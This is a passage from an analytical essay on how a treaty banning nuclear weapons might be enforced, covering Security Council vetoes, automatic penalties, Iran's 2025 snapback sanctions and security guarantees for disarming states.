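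Another possibility is to bar the accused state from voting. But if the United States could not vote in the present Council, China would have about 56 per cent of the remaining votes and could pass a two-thirds motion with Russia. If China could not vote, the United States would have about 74 per cent and could pass the motion alone. Neither government seems likely to sign a treaty that put its main rival in charge of judging it.

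Negotiators could choose another formula, such as capping the largest weight at 20 per cent or dividing some votes equally among members. But the strongest states would then be more exposed to an unfriendly majority, which Zedillo's weights were meant to avoid. Weighting votes by military spending would also reward states for arming, which is at odds with disarmament.

### Can a treaty authorise force without the Council?

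Zedillo's plan requires the permanent members to change the Council. Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, examined whether states could create their own enforcer in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, without changing the Council. His article also addresses mass atrocities, where a veto can stop the Council from acting too.

In his design, a new organisation would inspect, settle disputes, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, authorise military action. All five permanent members would belong to it and would probably lead it, but none could block a decision alone. Either the full membership or an executive council of a few dozen might authorise force, probably by supermajority. The drafters could also require the support of most states in the region concerned. The Security Council would keep its primary responsibility, and the new organisation would act when a veto, or the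 threat of one, prevented the Council from doing so.

The drafters would also have to decide what happens when members disagree. Two existing treaties handle this differently for inspections of a suspected violator. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to cancel it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour out of 51. Applying the chemical weapons rule to military strikes would make enforcement very hard to stall, but few governments would be likely to accept it.

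The first legal obstacle is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans force against any state's territory or political independence, as well as any other force that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Self-defence under Article 51 would rarely cover a breakout that inspectors catch early. Koplow's example is Osiraq, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel bombed in 1981 because it expected Iraq to use the plutonium for weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously. Critics argued that there was still plenty of time for diplomacy. A strike on an unfinished weapons plant would therefore need another legal basis, which the new organisation would have to supply.

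Article 103 of the UN Charter seems to rule out giving enforcement to a body without a veto, because members' obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other treaty. Normally, when the same states sign two treaties on one subject, the newer one governs, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a single exception, for Article 103. Koplow mentions that states might try to write a treaty that applies "notwithstanding" the Charter, but he does not rely on this idea.

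Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) raise a further problem, because a treaty that conflicts with one is void under the Vienna Convention. The bans on slavery and genocide are examples. There is no official list, but most lawyers would include the ban on force in Article 2(4).

Koplow's answer to both problems is that no conflict exists, because the members of the new organisation would have consented to its use of force when they joined. He goes through Article 2(4) phrase by phrase:

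- The force would not really be "against" the state, because the state agreed to it in advance and in effect asked for it.
- It would respect the state's political independence, because joining the treaty was an exercise of that independence.
- It would leave the state's territory intact, because the operation would be temporary and could not detach any land.
- It would fit the purposes of the United Nations, which include international security as well as peace.

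Koplow says this power of consent does not extend to slavery or genocide. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops into its country, so an invasion is illegal partly because the government has not consented. Consent is irrelevant to whether something is slavery or genocide, so no state can make them lawful by agreeing to them.

This is a good answer, but it depends on treating two kinds of consent as equivalent. A government that invites foreign troops wants them there when they arrive. In Koplow's case an earlier government consented, perhaps decades ago, and the present one is fighting them. He admits that agreeing to force against oneself "may seem almost incoherent", and that it makes sense only because time passes between the promise and the strike.

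To show that states may bind themselves this far, Koplow notes that they have voluntarily ceded territory, opened military sites to foreign inspectors and handed over the conduct of their defence. East Germany ended its own existence by merging with West Germany. If a state can abolish itself, it might seem that it can also accept a limited right of others to attack it. Louise Doswald-Beck, one of the lawyers Koplow cites, rejects this inference. She argues that international law has no rule against states merging but has a strong rule against force, so a state's freedom to merge does not show that it may consent to being invaded.

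Another question is whether a government can bind all its successors. A state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, but a fundamental change of circumstances sometimes lets a state out of a treaty, and arms control treaties typically let members withdraw after three or six months' notice. David Wippman, another of Koplow's sources, has proposed requiring a state's consent both when it signs and when the intervention takes place. His rule would prevent a good deal of abuse, but it would be useless against breakout because the violator could refuse consent and so would in effect have a veto.

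### What has happened under treaties like this

Koplow reviews how earlier agreements of this kind worked. In 1960 a treaty made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of newly independent Cyprus and gave each a right to act to restore the constitutional settlement between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. After a Greek-sponsored coup in 1974, Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded and occupied the northern third of the island. Members of the Security Council criticised the interference but did not fundamentally challenge the treaty. Turkish troops were still there when Koplow wrote, more than forty years later.

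In 1989 the United States invaded Panama and removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega, arguing in part that the Panama Canal treaties allowed it to protect the canal. Most legal commentators rejected the American case. The international law scholar Louis Henkin wrote that a treaty authorising such an invasion would be void anyway. Wippman thought Panama could validly have granted a right to protect the canal, because the right was too narrow to seriously threaten Panama's independence.

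The most alarming version came from the Soviet Union, which claimed under the Brezhnev Doctrine that a country in the socialist camp could not leave and that its allies could use force to stop it. Soviet leaders relied on this kind of reasoning in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, although no treaty text clearly contained consent to such force.

The African Union comes closest to what Koplow wants. A 2002 protocol affirms its right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, even if that state objects, and that state takes no part in the decision. Other governments have largely tolerated this, but by 2016 the African Union had not formally used the power. Wippman suspected that other governments accepted it mainly because they welcomed any means of ending Africa's conflicts, and he did not expect them to accept a similar power elsewhere.

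These cases support Koplow on the narrow point that states can make such promises without other governments treating the treaties as void. They are less encouraging about how the promises work, because where an outside power did use force citing prior consent, it was much stronger than its target and generally had aims of its own. Koplow would guard against this by requiring a collective vote and forbidding occupation or a change of government. Those limits would be hard to apply, because the same rulers could stay in power and restart a weapons programme after a strike destroyed it.

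Koplow concludes that the plan "could work" but that it "remains a close case" for three reasons. It concerns military force, which the Charter has left almost entirely to the Security Council since 1945. It intrudes on national decisions about armaments, where states have always resisted outsiders. And it has to be permanent, so every member gives up the right to change its mind.

Koplow suggests that the Security Council could strengthen the legal case by endorsing the new organisation in a Chapter VII resolution, or that states could amend the Charter. Any permanent member could block either step, but he expects them not to, because such a treaty would exist only if the great powers had already agreed to it. That seems right, but it means the treaty could remove the veto on this subject only if the permanent members were willing to give it up. In 2015, Russia, China and the United States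 resisted a much smaller concession, a voluntary code of conduct for limiting the use of the veto, which 104 countries supported.

The new organisation would also have power only over states that had joined it. Koplow leaves holdouts to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, although he thinks the United States, Russia and China together could compel every other state to join.

### Should judges decide who has broken the ban?

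Zedillo and Koplow both leave the decision about a violation to governments. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, wanted to give part of that decision to a court. He sees the Security Council's main weakness as a lack of legitimacy, because its members are unequal, its permanent members can protect themselves, and it follows almost no principles except its own procedure. In *Beyond the Security Debate*, he describes its present role as that of a "self-serving judge, jury, and executioner". A court would have to treat like cases alike, which might make enforcement easier for weaker states to accept.

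He proposes that the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, should decide whether a state has complied with the ban. States can already agree to be bound by the court's rulings on what a treaty means or whether a state has breached it. The Security Council would then carry out the court's decision.

Mian's alternative is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. When he wrote, its members had not yet defined the crime of aggression, and he thought the definition might include developing a nuclear weapon. The definition they adopted in 2010 requires the use of armed force, so it would not cover a leader who builds a bomb but does not use it. The court's members would have to agree on a new crime to prosecute such a leader.

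A court could help resolve some of the disputes that make violations hard to punish. Judges could rule on whether an undeclared enrichment plant breaches the treaty, and a ruling against the accused state would make it more embarrassing for that state's friends to call the case a pretext. But judges have no inspectors or satellites of their own, so they would depend on evidence from governments and the IAEA. A government that distrusted American intelligence in the Council would probably distrust it in court too.

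Perkovich and Acton replied briefly, in the same Carnegie Endowment essay, that they had doubts about how quickly and effectively courts could act. The doubt about speed is serious, because if a state needs only days or weeks to turn diverted material into a bomb, a court that hears both sides will usually rule too late. Judges could issue emergency orders while a case continues, but a government racing to complete a weapon would have little reason to obey. A court would be more useful against a slow programme like Iran's, which governments argued about for years.

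Mian leaves punishment to the Security Council, so a permanent member that lost in court could veto any action against it. He notes that the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's authority for many years, until the court ruled against it. In 1996 the court held unanimously that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion, but the opinion had little effect on any of the nuclear-weapon states in the NPT.

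### What if two bodies give contrary orders?

A new body would need clear rules about its relationship with the Council, because both could claim the right to decide. Suppose inspectors find a hidden enrichment plant in a state that has a friend among the permanent members. The Council unanimously agrees on sanctions, demands that all states refrain from force, and gives the government six months to open the site. After two months, intelligence agencies conclude that the government is building a bomb. The new body votes by a large majority for air strikes, but the friendly permanent member vetoes a similar resolution in the Council.

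Each state that has offered aircraft now has an authorisation from the new organisation and an earlier order from the Council not to attack. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty overrides their duties under the new treaty. Koplow's argument from consent does not obviously help, because even if the accused state has agreed to the strikes, the participating states would still be disobeying a binding order of the Council. The friendly permanent member would also veto any attempt to withdraw the order, so it could protect the accused state by agreeing to an early resolution and then refusing to change it.

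The bodies could also disagree about when the new organisation may act. Koplow wants it to act when a veto has blocked the Council, but a permanent member can stall without a veto by asking for another inspection report or proposing more talks, and insisting that the Council is still dealing with the matter. If a court decided on compliance, as Mian wants, it might find the evidence insufficient just as the treaty organisation was voting for force. The accused government would then cite whichever decision suited it, and governments that did not want to take part would have a respectable excuse.

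Drafters could reduce these risks. The treaty could make one body's finding on compliance final and set a short deadline after which the new organisation may act if the Council has not. The Council could accept both rules in advance, in a resolution with no expiry date, and state that its later orders would not prevent the organisation from using force. Such a resolution would be hard to undo, since any one permanent member could veto its repeal, but all five would have to agree to adopt it.

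## Could penalties be made automatic?

Any body that votes on penalties can delay or refuse them. Negotiators could instead agree in advance on penalties that take effect without a vote. In the system Perkovich and Acton sketch, the treaty would list specific signs that a state was trying to acquire nuclear weapons. If inspectors properly established that a state showed one of these signs, all other states would have to take steps such as freezing their investments there, or no longer trading with it or selling it arms.

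If automatic penalties worked, other states would be nearly certain to act on a violation they detected. In the calculation based on Iklé's question, even a small penalty would then deter a state that expected inspectors to catch it.

Negotiators would have to choose carefully which signs trigger automatic penalties. An undeclared enrichment plant is easy to include. Polonium-210 is harder, because it also has civilian uses. A longer list would detect a weapons programme earlier, but would also penalise more states that were not building a weapon.

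States designing automatic penalties would also have to decide who makes the finding of non-compliance that triggers them. The United States was trying to prevent such a finding when it lobbied the IAEA's board on behalf of South Korea. If a board of governments makes the finding, the politics would move there from the Security Council. If the inspectors make it, a few technical officials could cut off a country's trade.

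### Why governments would hesitate

Perkovich and Acton thought automatic penalties would be "politically explosive" whether or not governments agreed to them. Judging by past behaviour, they expected governments to insist on considering each case separately. Few would commit their authority, let alone their armed forces, to a dangerous confrontation whose circumstances they could not foresee.

Domestic opponents could attack a government whether or not it accepted automatic penalties. If it kept the right to decide case by case, they could say that enforcement was too weak to justify giving up the nuclear deterrent. If it accepted automatic penalties, they could say that its own country might be punished after a false accusation, or because inspectors caught it rebuilding nuclear weapons before they caught the neighbour whose secret programme had prompted it.

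The violator might also be one of the world's strongest economies. States that cut off investment in it would have reason to fear retaliation, economic or worse. An automatic rule would let them say they had no choice, but Perkovich and Acton doubted this excuse would stop a powerful state from retaliating. They concluded that governments would probably not agree on strong automatic measures.

Patricia Lewis, a physicist who had directed the UN's disarmament research institute, agreed in her reply that automatic enforcement, or a fixed scale of reprisals, would not work in practice. She expected politics and the circumstances of each case to prevail. But she thought consistent enforcement was perhaps the greatest challenge in nuclear disarmament, and she listed Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria as cases where it had been badly lacking. Automatic penalties are the most direct remedy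 for that inconsistency, so a government that rejects them needs another way to persuade smaller states that the rules apply to everyone.

### How often would the penalties hit an innocent state?

False accusations could outnumber correct ones because real violations would be rare. Suppose inspectors watch 50 states, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that they wrongly conclude that a given innocent state is building a weapon. Suppose also that one state does build a weapon each decade, and that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Over ten years, the inspectors would make 500 yearly judgements, producing about 5 false accusations and an average of 0.9 correct ones. If each accusation triggered a penalty automatically, only about 15 per cent of the penalties would be justified.

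These rates are invented. The result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, because innocent states far outnumber guilty ones. Even if inspectors caught every real violation, the justified share would rise only to 17 per cent.

| Yearly chance of a false alarm per state (%) | False triggers in ten years | True triggers in ten years | Justified share of triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 15 |
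| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 26 |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 95 |

Inspectors would have to make fewer than two mistakes in every thousand yearly judgements for an automatic penalty to be more likely right than wrong. If they were wrong 1 per cent of the time, an innocent state would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of having its trade cut off within the decade. Some false alarms might be deliberate. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

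A second review would reduce false triggers. If a separate panel cleared nine out of ten innocent states and wrongly cleared one in ten guilty ones, there would be an average of 0.5 false triggers and about 0.8 true ones per decade, so roughly 62 per cent of triggers would be justified. But the panel would need time, and a state close to a bomb might build one before the panel decided. The panel would also give governments another body to pressure.

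After the first embargo on an innocent country, governments would be slower to carry out the next one. That would lower the chance of action, which automatic penalties are supposed to push close to 1. Negotiators could reduce the damage by making only mild measures automatic, such as extra inspections, which do little harm to an innocent state. But mild penalties deter less, so negotiators would still need a way to decide on harsher ones.

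### The League of Nations and Italy

Governments have accepted an automatic penalty before. Under Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, a member that went to war in breach of its promise to try peaceful settlement first was automatically considered to have committed an act of war against all the other members. They undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. These economic measures needed no vote, but the League's Council could only recommend military action.

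Members soon weakened this commitment. In 1921 the League's Assembly adopted guidelines that allowed members to impose sanctions in stages and left each to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. A government that did not want to act could therefore say that there had been no breach. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, no member applied Article 16.

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 was a clearer case. Four days later, every member of the League Council except Italy accepted that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and fifty of the fifty-four states at the Assembly soon agreed. A committee drew up sanctions under which members were to stop selling arms to Italy, lending it money, buying its goods and supplying it with certain materials, including rubber, tin and aluminium. The sanctions began on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion,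 far faster than the Security Council acted against Iran.

But the committee left out oil, which Italy had to import to fight the war. One reason was that the United States, the world's largest producer, did not belong to the League and might have supplied whatever oil members stopped selling. The British and French governments also feared that Mussolini would answer an oil embargo with war, and France in particular wanted his help against Germany. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia. The press exposed the plan and Hoare resigned.

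In February 1936 the League's experts estimated that an oil embargo would take three months or a little longer to work if American sales did not rise above their earlier level. League members never imposed one. Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May, and the League ended its sanctions in July. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later wrote that Mussolini had told Hitler an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Mussolini may have been exaggerating, since the experts had estimated months, but he treated oil as the sanction that mattered.

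The members agreed on the facts, and the treaty required them to cut off all trade at once, but they still negotiated a list of sanctions that Italy could survive. Italy was not one of the strongest powers, so Perkovich and Acton's worry about retaliation applies to medium-sized violators too. The case is weaker evidence against making mild penalties automatic, because the members did carry out the sanctions that cost them little.

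### How snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a more modern design. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 and set up a ten-year framework for carrying it out. Western governments wanted to be able to bring back the UN sanctions even if Russia or China objected, and the negotiators found a way to turn the veto around:

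1. A state in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions came back.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so a single member could restore sanctions, whereas normally a single member can block them. Russia and China voted for this arrangement in 2015. But snapback was less automatic than Perkovich and Acton's design, because a government had to choose to start the process and a finding by inspectors could not start it.

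The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the return of UN sanctions in August 2020, claiming that it still counted as a participant under Resolution 2231. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the claim, including Britain and France, and the Council took no action. The Trump administration announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement.

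Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until August 2025, less than two months before the framework was due to expire. In July they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran took certain steps, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London. The three governments thus waited about six years to use a mechanism that took 30 days. They had diplomatic reasons for waiting, but a violator could exploit such a delay.

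On 19 September 2025 the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025) reports that a week later Russia and China proposed extending the sanctions relief by six months to give diplomacy more time, and lost by the same margin. A resolution needs nine votes to pass, so both would have failed even without the Western powers' vetoes.

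The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in London). By the British government's count, six Council resolutions came back into force. The penalties included an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on producing nuclear-related technology, according to Daily Excelsior's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline*. Iran was again required to stop all enrichment.

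### How much force do the restored sanctions have?

Russia rejected the result at once. RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, quoted Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Polyansky, as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia later added that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry had taken the whole Iranian nuclear file off the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu. This second argument fails if snapback was valid, because the old resolutions had then been back in force for three weeks by that date, and they have no end date.

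China's ambassador argued in June 2026 that the Council had never reached a consensus on snapback, according to the UN meeting summary *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. But snapback was created so that sanctions could return without a consensus. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions on Iran as restored and has put the old sanctions list back on its website.

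The sanctions also brought back a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations. The whole committee had to approve the panel's members, but it never approved the names the UN Secretary-General proposed. The panel therefore did no work during its year-long mandate, and Russia and China vetoed its renewal in September 2026 (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

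At the June meeting, Russia and China objected to discussing the sanctions at all. They could not veto the discussion because the vote was procedural, and they lost eleven to two. The American representative complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular 90-day report. Liberia proposed that the Secretary-General's staff report in the meantime.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance. The next day Russia and China were opposing an effort to get the sanctions committee working again (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On the day the two countries vetoed a US proposal for UN experts, the United States said it would turn to appointing a chair for the committee and updating its list of sanctioned people and companies. France said it would study ways to enforce the sanctions,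 and Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentioned a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one for North Korea, as one possibility. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

Whether a state applies the sanctions depends on which side of the legal dispute it is on. The European Union, Britain and Japan restored their own measures against Iran in the autumn of 2025, and Turkey froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list. A year later, Britain told the General Assembly that the sanctions were fully in force and binding on every member state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Russia and China regard them as void. Pakistan has avoided endorsing them in its Security Council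 votes and abstentions.

Nobody can say with much confidence how well the remaining governments comply, because the panel meant to monitor them never met. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said its experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. She was accusing her government's rivals, but her claim is consistent with the North Korean case, in which Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions it was helping to violate.

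In 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, proposed judging snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate a working panel of experts. By that standard it has failed. It has not brought Iran back into compliance either. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

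Snapback nonetheless removed the veto from the decision to punish, which no other arrangement for the Council has done. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, and governments that wanted to apply them had a legal basis for doing so. Russia and China could still refuse to apply the sanctions themselves, and could use their vetoes and the committee's consensus rule to disable the monitoring. A future treaty could not force a great power to stop trading with a friendly state, but it could protect the monitoring by giving the monitoring body permanent staff and funding before any violation, and a mandate that continues unless the Council votes to end it.

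### A standing resolution for every violator

Snapback applied to one country, but Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, had earlier proposed something similar for all countries. The Security Council would adopt one "generic binding resolution" that names no country and would take effect whenever the IAEA found a state in non-compliance with its safeguards, the inspection rules for civilian nuclear material.

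The consequences would be fairly mild. Inspectors would immediately gain powers beyond their normal ones, and the state would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing for a fixed, renewable period. It would also have to accept a safeguards agreement that stays in force even if it leaves the NPT.

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, wanted a much harsher version. If a violator had not put matters right by a deadline, the Council's response would escalate every two weeks:

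| Week | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1 | A demand that the state verifiably reverse course within two weeks |
| 3 | Suspension of all international commerce with it |
| 5 | An end to commercial flights |
| 7 | A naval and air blockade |
| 9 | Military action |

Christopher Ford, a lawyer who had worked on non-proliferation in the State Department under George W. Bush, examined both plans in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (2009). He first asked whether the Council could use its Chapter VII powers against a hypothetical future offender, and could think of no persuasive reason why not. International law has few detailed rules of procedure, and one of the clearer ones is that the Council may bind all UN members.

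The Council had already moved partway in this direction in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution requires every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. It also names no country, but it places the same duties on every state and does not set a punishment for one that later breaks its promises.

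Ford thought a larger problem was that either plan would in effect let the IAEA's board in Vienna take over the job the Charter gives the Council, which is to decide how to respond to a particular threat. The five permanent members normally have to agree before the Council can act, but under these plans penalties would go ahead unless the five agreed to stop them. He asked why Russia and China would accept that.

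Ford also doubted that the IAEA's board would do better. He attended its meetings from 2003, after the discovery of Iran's secret plants, and describes a technical institution that turned political as Iran's supporters resisted a referral to the Security Council. The board took more than three years to report Iran's violations, although its statute required it to report them. Ford was an official on one side of that dispute and is scathing about the others, including the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, but the delay is a matter of record. It happened when a finding led only to a debate in New York. Members would fight much harder to prevent a finding that led directly to a blockade.

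His last objection is to Ramberg's deadline for correcting violations. When inspectors discovered a secret Iranian site, Iran usually let them in eventually, sometimes after cleaning the building or, at one site, demolishing it and removing the topsoil. If a state could avoid punishment by opening a site after inspectors found it, it would risk little by working in secret, because it would have to declare only what they discovered and could keep the rest. Iklé had made the same complaint about responses that only restore the situation before the violation. To avoid this, an automatic rule would have to punish the concealment itself, even after the state has opened the site.

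Ford concluded that a standing resolution had a chance of adoption only if it was modest and limited to the IAEA's own work, much like Goldschmidt's version. He did not expect the Council to adopt even that, and it has not.

Six years after he wrote, however, Russia and China accepted snapback, which took away their veto in one case. They seem to have accepted it because it was limited and Iran had agreed to it. They knew which country it covered and which sanctions would return, since they had voted for those sanctions themselves, and it expired after ten years. A nuclear-free world would need an arrangement that covers every country, including Russia and China, and never expires. Both governments have also now seen how snapback works when they are in the minority.

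Goldschmidt's mild penalties would do less harm in the false-alarm example than Ramberg's harsh ones. If five innocent states in a decade had to admit extra inspectors and pause enrichment, the burden would be real but bearable, and the inspectors might clear them, whereas five mistaken blockades would probably destroy the treaty. Extra inspections cannot stop a determined government, but they could give other states better evidence before they decide whether to use force or heavier sanctions.

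### Leaving the treaty to escape punishment

A government that expects punishment under a treaty might leave it. Article X of the NPT allows a member to withdraw, with three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, after inspectors had found it in breach. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served most of a notice period in 1993.

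Perkovich and Acton call this "dishonourable withdrawal". They also use the term when a state collects nuclear technology for civilian use under the treaty and then leaves to build a bomb with it. They ask whether a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should allow withdrawal at all. One state's departure would endanger all the others. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, is a precedent for omitting a withdrawal clause.

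All recent arms control agreements let states withdraw. Governments would give up that right only if they trusted the Security Council both to stop others from leaving illegally and to protect their own vital interests so well that they would never need to leave. Perkovich and Acton thought that strict conditions were more realistic than a complete ban on withdrawal. The treaty could define the circumstances that justify leaving, require long consultations first, and forbid withdrawal by any state that inspectors have found in breach. Robert Einhorn, a former US assistant secretary of state, had suggested that a state leaving the NPT should have to accept inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq in late 2002, to show that it had not already started a weapons programme.

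The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Strengthening Enforcement* proposed another standing resolution, for states that leave the NPT. The Security Council would declare that a departing state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. Whether or not it had broken the rules, the state would also lose the use of nuclear material, plants and technology obtained from other countries, and would have to dismantle them, destroy them or send them back under inspection. If it did not, the Council or the supplying states could authorise their destruction as a last resort. Suppliers would have trouble justifying that on their own under the UN Charter.

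Withdrawal has an advantage as a trigger for automatic penalties because the state announces it, so inspectors cannot report it by mistake and allies cannot deny it. The same is true of a refusal to let inspectors into a site. Rules tied to such public acts would avoid most of the false alarms in the example above, but would miss a state that cheats secretly while remaining in the treaty.

Automatic penalties could still punish the wrong state. If one country is secretly building a bomb and its neighbour openly withdraws to protect itself, the neighbour would trigger the penalty. A mild penalty would again be easier to defend. A departing state might have to accept continued inspection and return what it had imported, while governments would decide separately whether to cut off its trade.

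Suppliers could also write the penalty into their contracts. Goldschmidt proposed that countries receive nuclear cooperation only if they agree to keep the supplied equipment and material under inspection even after leaving the NPT. Perkovich and Acton suggested adapting this to a ban by requiring buyers either to accept that condition or to give up their right to withdraw. No vote would be necessary, because the buyer would have accepted the terms to get the reactor. But this would not constrain the United States, Russia or China, which can build their own reactors and enrichment plants.

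## Could great powers guarantee the safety of states that disarm?

A state that doubts both the Security Council and automatic penalties might still disarm if a stronger state promised to protect it. Most American allies have relied on such security guarantees for decades instead of building nuclear weapons, but the United States backs those guarantees with its own nuclear arsenal. In a nuclear-free world, a great power would have to protect its allies with conventional forces alone, perhaps against a neighbour that had just built a bomb.

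### What a guarantee has to do

A guarantee works only if both the would-be violator and the state it threatens expect a stronger state to act against the violator. If the threatened state doubts this, it will start rebuilding its own nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, thought the threatened state was much harder to convince. By his estimate, a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed a 95 per cent chance to feel safe.

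Healey's percentages depend on how much each side stands to lose. Suppose a violator gains *G* if nobody stops it and loses *P* if the guarantor acts, and let *q* be the probability that the guarantor acts. The violator is better off holding back if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*). If the guarantor would respond with nuclear weapons, *P* might be 19 times *G*, so any chance above 5 per cent is enough. If it would respond with a conventional war in which the violator loses twice what it hoped to gain, the chance has to be more than a third.

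For the threatened state, let *D* be the harm it expects if the guarantor does nothing, and *K* the cost of rebuilding its own weapons, including any penalties. It can afford to rely on the guarantee if (1 − *q*)*D* is less than *K*. If *D* is twice *K*, even odds will do. If *D* is 20 times *K*, it needs a 95 per cent chance. A large country far from the violator might accept even odds, but Israel, which a few warheads could destroy, would want near certainty. (This assumes that rebuilding would remove the danger completely. It often would not, so the real thresholds are probably somewhat lower.)

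### Promises to consult, to go to the Council and to fight

Governments have offered threatened states promises of very different strength. A promise to consult commits a government to a meeting. A promise to seek Security Council action commits it to raise the matter there, but other members can block help. A promise to fight commits the guarantor to treat an attack on the protected state as a reason to use its own forces.

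The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255 in June 1968, just before the NPT opened for signature. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had each declared that they would seek immediate Council action if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. The Council welcomed their intention to help in accordance with the Charter, but did not require any state to act.

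India had wanted a stronger guarantee than Resolution 255. After China tested its first bomb in 1964, Indian leaders asked the nuclear powers what protection they could offer. India abstained on the resolution, refused to join the NPT and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Taiwan's government held China's seat on the Council when the resolution passed, but the government in Beijing took it over in 1971 and could then veto any Council action to help India against China.

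In April 1995, a month before the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984. This time all five nuclear-weapon states promised to bring a nuclear attack or threat to the Council and seek help for the victim. The Council also listed medical and humanitarian aid and compensation from the aggressor as possible forms of help. These would matter after a nuclear attack but would do little to reassure a country that feared one.

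NATO members made the strongest of these promises in Article 5 of their 1949 treaty, under which an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. But each ally has to take only "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. An ally could meet the letter of the article by sending only supplies. The promise is more credible than its wording suggests because the allies train together, have a joint command and station troops on one another's territory.

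The table compares these promises with the Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine received when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

| Text | When it applies | What the signers promised |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 255 (1968) | Nuclear attack on, or nuclear threat to, a non-nuclear NPT member | Three powers declared that they would seek Council action |
| Resolution 984 (1995) | The same | Five powers would take the case to the Council and seek help for the victim |
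| Budapest Memorandum (1994) | Aggression against Ukraine, or a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons | Seek immediate Council action |
| Budapest Memorandum (1994) | Any question about the signers' commitments | Consult |
| NATO's Article 5 (1949) | Armed attack on a member | Assist at once, by whatever means each ally thinks necessary |

Only the promise to consult would clearly apply when inspectors found a secret enrichment plant, because building a bomb is neither an armed attack nor a nuclear threat. NATO members can also consult under Article 4 when one of them feels threatened. A guarantee for a nuclear-free world would have to apply earlier than Article 5 does, while the violator was still building its bomb. International law restricts strikes at that stage, but a guarantor could lawfully send troops, aircraft and missile defences to the threatened state if its government invited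 them. These deployments would not stop the violator from building a bomb, but they might persuade the threatened state not to build one too.

### What Ukraine received in Budapest

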